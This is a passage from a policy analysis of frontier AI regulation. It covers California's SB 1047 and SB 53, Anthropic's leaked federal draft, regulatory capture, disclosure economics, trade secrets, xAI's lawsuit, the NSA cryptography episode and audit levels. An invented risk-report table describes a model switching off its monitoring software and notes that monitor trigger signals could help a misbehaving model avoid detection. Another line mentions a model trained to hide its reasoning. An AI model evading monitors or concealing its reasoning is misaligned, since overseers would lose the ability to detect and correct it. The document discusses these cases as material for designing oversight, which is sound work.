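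It offers less evidence about the other routes, and it may miss some of the effects of comments, because a developer's most persuasive evidence is often an unpublished test result, which needs no citation. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources, and they could not measure the effect on final rules because many of the dockets had not produced any. They also point to Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules, in which agencies made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment.

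Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, and government sources at more than twice the rate. The researchers suspect that companies write from experience and leave the legal case to their associations. A drafter who reads only developers' own comments may therefore miss the industry's most useful arguments and its most self-interested ones. California's legislators heard both kinds of argument over two years.

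### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version would have created a state Frontier Model Division, made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and let the attorney general sue before a model had harmed anyone.

In July Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company wanted him to drop the new division and have the state punish developers for catastrophes instead of enforcing precautions in advance. Wiener accepted part of this in August. He removed the division and the perjury clause, leaving a board inside an existing agency to issue guidance and set audit standards. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" as in the earlier text. The attorney general could seek penalties only after actual harm or when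 a model posed an imminent risk, but could still ask a court to order a developer to stop.

Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it and argued that the federal government should make such rules.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, he rejected the view that California had no role. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting.

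A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. The stated objection therefore can't fully explain why he accepted one bill and not the other. The duties had changed much more than the coverage. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its proposed requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

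Legislators weakened SB 53 further in September 2025, shortly before they passed it.

| Clause | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 before the September amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Required | Required from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat offenses | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | State board | Attorney general | Legislature, advised by a state department |
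| Money threshold | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Covered by the general duty to keep safety records | Published | Confidential summary to the state |

For the training run priced earlier at $139 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $13.9 million and later penalties of up to $41.7 million. The amendments to SB 53 also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

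The Assembly committee wrote that legislators made these changes "to address opposition concerns". The declared opponents it listed were business groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted amendments. Anthropic was among the supporters. Companies can belong to an association that opposes a bill they endorse, so a drafter should ask each company whether it agrees with its association's letter.

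Some people outside the companies also preferred the narrower approach. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53's "respect for technical reality", according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. That is a fair defense of dropping clauses that engineers could not carry out, but it doesn't explain the tenfold cut in the penalty. It also doesn't explain dropping the audit clause, which was evidently workable, because Illinois enacted one in 2026 that starts two years earlier than California's would have.

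### The federal draft that Anthropic circulated

The California amendments went through a legislature that publishes successive versions of its bills, but in Washington, Anthropic's proposed text became public only because someone leaked it. Politico obtained the draft and reported on October 16, 2026 that the company had been pitching it to lawmakers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals in its June framework.

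The text would have required outside evaluators to assess developers and their models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft with the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. However, the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security, models that escape containment,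 and the risks of automated AI research.

The clause on stopping a model attracted the most anger. Commerce would have to make its own case in federal court that the model was dangerous, and the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the earlier example, a 60-day delay cost the firm $2 billion and saved the public $2.5 billion in expected damage. The draft would have directed the judge to consider the firm's loss, but the damage to the public would count only if Commerce argued it well.

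Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended this threshold as coming directly from California law, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The scale of harm does match, but SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk, and its definition determines what companies must plan for and report. Anthropic's draft used the definition to determine when the government could act, and also required the danger to be imminent. A model that could teach a beginner to make a pathogen is a material risk from the day of its release, but whether the risk is imminent might depend on whether anybody is known to be trying to make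 one.

Cimino repeated the company's worry that a government could abuse the power to halt a model, and compared the procedure to urgent action against workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He added that even the workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. A similar order for AI, lasting a few days and followed by a full hearing, would address much of Cimino's concern about abuse without leaving a dangerous model in use during the legal dispute.

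The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state laws overridden only by a "rigorous" federal law. It is hard to call a law rigorous if evaluators certify themselves and no agency can raise the standard later.

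Cimino said the company would revise the language on state laws to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. On December 7 Amodei acknowledged mistakes in the process. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it, and that his team had gone beyond the work's intended scope.

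A request from Congress makes the episode more ordinary, but no less important for a drafter. Small legislative offices often ask interested groups for wording, and the first complete text tends to become the one everyone else amends. When a company writes that text, its lawyers settle dozens of small questions that its public proposals never mentioned, such as what a judge must consider. An office that wants such help can also ask a safety group and a rival developer for text on the same clause, and publish all three versions so that critics can examine them. Critics found the problems in Anthropic's draft within days of seeing it.

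Companies can also influence a bill by withholding their support. In the autumn of 2026, three US senators were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to unnamed Punchbowl News sources relayed in the Newsquawk headline *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*. The account does not establish whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or a weaker bill, which would greatly change how a drafter judged its influence.

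### Do large developers want rules that hurt their rivals?

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that damaged start-ups. Axios reported that he also called Amodei's November 2026 plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion also exists outside the political right. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticized Trump for rejecting regulation but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

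Economists call the strategy raising rivals' costs. Suppose a rule costs every covered company $20 million a year, whatever its size. (The numbers in this example are invented, apart from Anthropic's revenue.) At its third-quarter pace Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, so the rule would cost it 0.03% of revenue. A company with revenue of $500 million would pay 4%. If that company raised its prices and lost $50 million in sales, half of which went to the larger firm at a profit of 40 cents on the dollar, the larger firm would gain

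$50 million × ½ × 0.4 = $10 million

That is only half of what the rule costs the company. The strategy is profitable if the rule weakens more than two such rivals, but fails if the law exempts them.

SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main duties, and the September amendments widened the exemption. Anthropic cited the exemptions for start-ups as a reason to endorse the bill. They are a good answer to the charge that SB 53 protects large developers from small ones, but a less complete answer for the future. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold will cover many more models as the frontier advances, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply. California's annual review of the law's definitions could prevent that if legislators act on it.

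A rule can also hurt rivals without costing them money, by requiring something their business model makes impossible. A shutdown requirement that covered downloaded copies would effectively ban open models, while a company that sells access through its own servers could comply easily. A drafter can test for this by asking which business models could comply with a clause.

Anthropic also said it supported SB 53 because the law would require its competitors to publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic already did. This requirement raises rivals' costs, while Anthropic has little new to pay. But a clause that serves the motive Sacks describes can also serve the public interest. The public gains if the practice is a good one, and without a law each developer has reason to abandon it when competition gets harder.

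Developers also disagree about which rules they want, so it is difficult to treat them as a single interest. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI objected by letter and asked for a requirement closer to the Illinois one. OpenAI may have wanted a weaker rule, or just to avoid complying with two different ones. The second explanation is at least plausible, since the Illinois law includes outside audits. These disagreements help a drafter because each company has a reason to point out what is self-serving in the other's proposal.

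The leaked draft fits Sacks's theory badly. Its most criticized clauses would have helped every frontier developer, including Anthropic's closest rivals. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had been more worried that capture would produce a weak rule like this one than a strict rule that shuts out competitors.

### A test for capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in 2013, in work that Tran and colleagues cite, that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish any kind of capture. His approach is to state what the public interest would require, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused the move.

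A drafter can turn this into four questions and ask them about one clause at a time, because a whole bill usually contains too many bargains for a single answer.

| Question | SB 53's missing audits | The leaked draft's limits on blocking a model |
|---|---|---|
| What would have served the public? | The governor's expert group had stressed independent evaluation | A power that officials can use before a disaster, with a check against abuse |
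| Who moved the text? | Legislators, responding to opponents that were mainly trade associations | Anthropic's staff, at the request of congressional offices |
| Who gained? | Large developers, which avoided the cost and the scrutiny | Any developer whose model the government might want to stop |
| What would the rule have been otherwise? | Audits from 2030, or possibly another veto | The three December bills took a different approach |

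Someone has to answer the first question before looking at what companies asked for, or the answer will drift towards what the critic already believes. An independent report written before the lobbying began makes a good baseline. Reasonable people should still be able to dispute it, because if no argument could change the baseline, every compromise would look like regulatory capture.

The audit clause comes fairly close to meeting the test. The text moved away from what the experts had stressed, legislators said they were responding to opposition, and large developers benefited. The last question is harder to answer because Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so the alternative to a law without audits may have been no law. Suppose a legislator values the bill at 100 points with audits and 70 without, and thinks that dropping them raises the chance of a signature from 60% to 90%. The bill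 is then worth 60 points on average with audits and 63 without, so dropping them is slightly better for the public. If the chance with audits was actually 70%, keeping them would have been better. Opponents know this, so they have a strong incentive to exaggerate the risk of a veto.

Anthropic's draft was an attempt to influence a law, and it has so far been unsuccessful. It would count as capture only if similar limits appeared in a statute because of the company's efforts and served the public worse than the available alternatives.

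The last two questions are nearly impossible to answer years later from the final text. Legislative staff can answer them easily at the time by keeping a dated log of every substantive change, noting who proposed it, the reason given, and the wording it replaced. If a company says a clause is technically impossible, the log should also record what evidence the company offered and whether anyone outside the company checked it.

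## Deciding what developers must publish and what they may keep secret

A developer's risk report contains some facts the public should know and others that would mostly help a rival or a criminal, sometimes in the same sentence.

Developers guard their training methods because a competitor could use them to skip months of experiments. They guard model weights even more closely, since anyone who copies them has the finished product. Rivals could use a developer's product plans to decide when to cut prices or hurry a release, and a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone get around it. Patents and copyright protect AI technology rather poorly. Companies have therefore turned to trade secret lawsuits against competitors and former employees, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

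Keeping weights and safeguards secret protects the public as well as the company, while keeping training methods and product plans secret mainly protects the company's investment. Protecting that investment is a legitimate interest, but a legislature can weigh it against others.

Disclosure lets outsiders find mistakes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers found using one of its models, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was a subtler speed-up, and even a computer-checked proof of such a result needs human experts to confirm that it proves the right theorem.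 Outsiders can't do either check if a company publishes only its conclusion.

Published results also let customers and investors compare developers, and give legislators a better basis for their work than private briefings. In SB 53 the California Legislature named accountability, competition and public trust as the benefits of transparency.

### When companies disclose without a law

Some economists would expect the market to produce this information on its own. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. As an invented example, suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers will pay $1 million for each point they expect a product to have. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it.

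If nobody publishes, customers assume a score of 50 and pay $50 million. A developer with a score of 80 can then gain $30 million by publishing, and every developer above 50 gains something. Once those developers publish, customers realize that the rest average 25, so those above 25 publish too, then those above 12.5. In the end, only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

The result changes if publishing has a cost c, in millions of dollars, perhaps because rivals learn from the report. If every developer with a score above q publishes, customers assume that the silent ones average q/2. A developer with score q then publishes only if

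q − c > q/2, so q > 2c

With a cost of $20 million, every developer below 40 stays silent.

| Conditions | Who stays silent |
|---|---|
| Publishing is free and every developer has a result | Only the very worst |
| Publishing costs $20 million | Everyone below 40 |
| Publishing is free, but half the developers never ran the test | Untested developers, and tested ones below about 41 |
| Publishing costs $20 million and customers pay only $0.1 million per point | Everyone |

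The third row matters for new kinds of risk. Customers can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding a bad result or has no result, so they value all silent developers at the group's average, about 41. A developer that expects a bad score can therefore do better by not testing, and a rule that requires developers to publish results but not to test makes skipping the test more attractive.

The last row describes catastrophic risk fairly well. Customers pay little to protect strangers from a disaster, so even a developer with a perfect score would gain only $5 million from publishing, which would cost it $20 million.

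All four rows assume that developers can prove their scores. If they can't, a developer that scored 10 can claim 90 as easily as one that scored 90, so customers should ignore both claims. SB 53 helps a little by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses reasonable mistakes.

Evidence from the salad dressing market fits the theory with disclosure costs better than the theory without them. The economist Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Before the change, nearly all low-fat dressings were labeled voluntarily, but many of those highest in fat were not. Once the law required labels, the highest-fat dressings lost sales. AI developers will probably disclose less voluntarily than dressing makers did, because safety is harder to measure than fat content and an unsafe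 AI system can harm people other than its buyer.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, with one point for each of 100 indicators a company satisfied. The indicators covered how a company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed the least about training data, training computation, and the use and effects of their models after release.

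Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle: Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31). The researchers suspected that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no reason to lead. IBM probably has less to lose from openness, since it sells mainly to businesses and does not compete to build the most capable model.

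The fall in the average score overstates the change, because the researchers added new indicators and scored some secretive companies for the first time. The index also measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by publishing an excellent account of a dangerous model. The scores date from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so they are best used as a baseline for judging whether the new laws made companies more open.

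### What the law accepts as a secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. California's definition is similar.

A training method usually qualifies easily as a trade secret. A bad safety result is a weaker candidate, because the company mostly fears how customers will react, not how a rival might use the information. But courts also protect knowledge of what doesn't work ("negative know-how"), so a developer might argue that disclosing a failed safeguard would save a competitor an expensive experiment. That would justify withholding technical details, but hardly the fact that the safeguard failed.

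SB 53 lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for five years. Readers would learn very little from a note reading only "trade secret." A useful note might read, "We removed two sentences naming the supplier of our monitoring software, for cybersecurity. They do not affect the risk rating."

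ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's guide, warns companies against redacting so much that the disclosure loses its purpose. They may not need to redact much, because SB 53 requires only summaries of a model's risk assessments and their results. A developer must justify any redaction, but it can leave an awkward finding out of a summary without giving a reason. It would still risk a penalty if the omission made the summary materially misleading. The bill history shows that an earlier version called for testing procedures "in specific detail", which would have been harder to evade.

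EU rules give the regulator more information than the public. Developers that sign the Code of Practice send the AI Office a full report on each covered model, including how they assessed and reduced its risks. They publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential. California's agencies have no equivalent right to see the full version of a published report. New York legislators passed a bill in 2025 that would have given officials unredacted safety protocols on request.

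California receives some information that the public cannot see, because its public records law exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use and reports from employees. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized, aggregated account of incidents. If only two companies are large enough to face the heaviest duties, as CSIS estimated, the office may have to make that account very vague so that readers can't guess which company it describes.

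Documents that developers give to a federal body such as the Commerce Department's AI testing center fall under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The act's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Companies once had to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected that test in a case about supermarkets' food stamp sales. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

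A developer's unpublished test results could easily meet that standard, whether or not a rival could use them. Congress did add a rule in 2016 that an agency may withhold a document only if it reasonably foresees harm from releasing it, but courts differ on what that requires for commercial information. A clause that protects "confidential business information" may therefore cover embarrassing results that a clause limited to "trade secrets" would not.

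### xAI's challenge to compulsory disclosure

Another California law, AB 2013, is now a test of how far a state can make AI companies disclose information. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers to post a high-level summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 topics that the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data contain personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights.

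Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025. The company described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It made three arguments:

- the law forces the company to speak, in violation of the First Amendment;
- forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property unconstitutionally;
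- the law is too vague.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's lawsuit against it continued. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but the company had to show that it was likely to. That was difficult because xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). On appeal, California similarly argued that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

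The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the appeal on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28, and the disclosure requirement remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so even a ruling for California would leave xAI's underlying claims undecided.

Much depends on how strictly the judges review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. Bernal used an intermediate test. California wants a more lenient test, which courts have applied when a state requires businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports a relaxed standard in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that transparency laws help people make informed decisions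 as consumers and citizens.

xAI would limit the lenient test to rules against deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. The research group LawAI warned that this reading would call into question many AI transparency rules, including parts of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and disclosure rules outside AI as well. The property and vagueness arguments are less of a threat to those laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Two of the law's supporters told Transformer they thought a victory for xAI unlikely.

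Recent decisions by the same court suggest that some disclosure requirements are more likely to survive a legal challenge than others. In 2024 it blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. In November 2026 it let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

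If the court continues to accept requirements to disclose measured facts more readily than requirements to disclose judgments, a rule that companies publish a model's release date and test scores should survive a legal challenge. A rule that a company publish its opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe would be more vulnerable. Drafters can reduce the legal risk by asking for specific facts and stating the purpose of each.

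California defends AB 2013 by saying it requires only high-level descriptions of training data, but this also reveals a weakness in the law. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and it is hard to see what a rival could do with that. But AI researchers who support the law told the court that undisclosed data can conceal "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination means that a model has seen the test questions during training, so its score can't be trusted. A list of broad sources wouldn't reveal it. Someone would have to search the data, which they could do under a confidentiality agreement without publishing any of it.

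### Disclosing how companies use their own models

Companies publish the least about a model before its release, when outsiders have no other way to study it. Before then, a company may use the model for months to write code, run experiments and prepare training data. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from this internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" they choose.

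*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what developers should disclose about the models they use internally. It proposes 15 questions about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Its definition of internal deployment includes models already on sale if the company also uses them for sensitive work such as AI research, since a public release doesn't make that work less risky.

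For companies unwilling to answer all 15, Charnock and colleagues would start with four:

- What worrying behavior does the company monitor for, and how would it respond?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most useful because its answer is a number that others can track over time. If the share of work on the next model that people check fell from 90% to 40% in a year, the public would learn of the drop without learning anything about how to build the model.

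Charnock and colleagues want a new report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. They discuss a 2026 proposal by Delaney and colleagues to base each report's level of detail on how much the risk has changed since the last one. A company whose models had barely changed could mostly confirm its previous report. This would save work, but the company would be the first to judge whether anything important had changed, so the fixed deadline is worth keeping.

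Some disclosures could increase the danger. If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing to automated research, its competitors might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public rounded figures and giving regulators or outside assessors the details. They also warn that forcing a company to publish what it finds may give it a reason to look less carefully.

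Charnock and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because their statements leave a written record. A record deters lying only if someone can later compare it with the facts and if being caught is expensive. California's maximum penalty is tiny compared with what a delayed release can cost. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, and they call for stronger oversight.

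### Sorting one risk report

Charnock and colleagues leave companies to decide, for now, which details to publish and which to share privately. A legislature could make more of those decisions itself by asking who could put a piece of information to good use and who could do harm with it. The example below applies these questions to eight items from an invented company's report.

| Item in the report | Who should see it | Reason |
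|---|---|---|
| With the model's help, 9 of 30 beginners completed a task related to biological weapons, against 3 of 30 using a search engine | Public | Outsiders can judge the risk, and the counts do not help an attacker |
| The task itself, with correct answers | Assessor only | Attackers could learn from it and developers could train models on it, but an outsider must judge whether it was hard enough |
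| During internal use, the model once switched off the software monitoring it | Public | Other developers can look for the same behavior; embarrassment is not a ground for secrecy |
| The exact signals that trigger the monitoring software | Assessor only | An attacker or a misbehaving model could use them to avoid detection |
| Experts reviewed about 60% of changes to the training process | Public | The figure shows how much human oversight remains but reveals little about methods |
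| Internal models' share of the company's computing rose from 30% to 55% in three months | Regulator only | It warns officials that research is becoming automated, but could prompt rivals to speed up |
| The mixture of training data and the training settings | Withheld | They are very valuable to rivals, and tests of the finished model usually say more about its dangers |
| The model weights | Withheld | An assessor can test the model on the company's computers without taking a copy |

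The test with beginners shows why the public needs the counts. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 9 against 3 about one time in ten. So the company could truthfully report that it had found no statistically significant effect, and most readers would never learn that the success rate had tripled. If the company published the counts, another scientist could see that the test was too small to settle the question and ask for a larger one.

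The company would probably object most to publishing the monitoring incident, which SB 53 does not require. Under the law, companies must report such deception only if it materially increases catastrophic risk, and even then the report goes confidentially to the state. A company that has to publish every incident also has less reason to look for them. One answer is to require the monitoring by law and let the company wait to publish the incident until it has fixed the problem.

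Other items can also move between rows. An assessor may need the training settings if, for example, the company trained the model in a way that taught it to hide its reasoning. The computing figures will be harmless to publish in two years, so a rule can set a date on which each confidential item becomes public unless the company justifies an extension. That way, items don't stay secret merely because nobody has reviewed them.

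### When the government asks for secrecy

Governments sometimes want less disclosure than researchers do. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling US officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

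On December 3 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency, which both breaks codes and protects government communications, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported that the administration had requested a pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies complied. On December 8 the agency disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A request to pause one line of research could be consistent with not slowing AI in general, but the terms of any request remain secret.

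Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics. They urged everyone to switch to those standards and planned to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027.

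Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their findings on the encryption flaws their models found, and they will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They also did not name the affected algorithms or announce a pause. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026) reports that the companies are adding safeguards to their public and internal models to stop people from using them to attack cryptography.

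A rough calculation supports warning people without explaining the method. Suppose a hostile group has a 20% chance each year of finding the weakness by itself, and the world needs three years to switch if nobody gives a warning. A warning cuts that to a year and a half. Publishing the full method also cuts it to a year and a half but raises the yearly chance to 50%. (All these figures are invented.) The chance that the group finds the weakness before the switch is complete is then:

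say nothing: 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

warn without the method: 1 − 0.8¹·⁵ ≈ 28%

publish everything: 1 − 0.5¹·⁵ ≈ 65%

A warning works in this case because people only have to adopt existing standards, which they can do without understanding the flaw. If no safe replacement existed, outside cryptographers would need the details to build one, and secrecy would be much harder to defend.

Even here, secrecy has drawbacks. Independent experts can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, and the government's warnings were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief reports that on December 2 three federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. Without more details, an organization with thousands of systems to replace may also struggle to decide which to replace first.

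Pausing the research is a separate question from keeping its results secret. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued in an essay that week, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, for careful disclosure but against slowing research, since no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The companies say they found weaknesses separately, which supports her reasoning. If a foreign laboratory is close behind, a pause mostly reduces the time defenders have to act.

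The best argument for a pause is that research can't be stolen if nobody has done it. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. In the calculation above, a pause would lower the 20% figure only by the part of the risk that comes from theft. Restricting the work to a small, well-guarded team would remove much of that risk while letting the research continue.

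The administration also kept its own role secret. VandeHei approved of how it handled the encryption findings, but compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. Under SB 53, a company that redacts a published report for national security must say so where it safely can. The law places no similar duty on a federal agency that asks a company to stay silent. Congress could require such requests to be in writing, to expire unless renewed, and to be sent to its intelligence committees, without revealing anything about the mathematics to attackers.

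## Checking claims that rest on secret evidence

A developer can let an outside assessor check a safety claim without making the evidence public. The assessor sees the evidence under a confidentiality agreement and publishes a conclusion. Readers have to trust the assessor, so they need to know what the assessor saw and what the developer could remove from the report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an assessment deserves. At the lower levels, the assessor relies mostly on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the assessor takes less on trust and examines the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

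Brundage and colleagues recommended Level 1, the best existing practice in January 2026, as a baseline for frontier AI. They made Level 2, which requires access to more secret information and relies less on the company's word, a near-term goal for the leading developers. They judged that Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. At Level 4, an assessor could rule out deception by the company about anything important. Assessments at the lower levels still depend partly on the company's honesty.

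| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and signed answers | What the company will state on the record | Whether the answers are true, and what the company itself has missed |
| Testing through an ordinary interface | That a model can do something | That it can't, and how the company uses it internally |
| Internal models and unredacted records | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion | Whether the records match daily practice |
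| Assessors inside the company | Whether safeguards work in daily use | Deliberate concealment, and anything outside the agreed scope |

### Questions and signed answers

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. The developer knows, for example, whether it trained the model on tasks very similar to those in the tests, and asking takes almost no effort.

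Specific questions work best because false answers to them can be exposed later. A former employee or a leaked document could disprove "We did not train this model on these tasks", but not "we take safety seriously". A rule that relies on signed answers should therefore require the name of a responsible executive, the exact version of the model and a date. A company that gave a false answer would also need everyone there who knew better to stay silent. But even honest answers can't reveal a danger that the company has missed.

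### Testing through an ordinary interface

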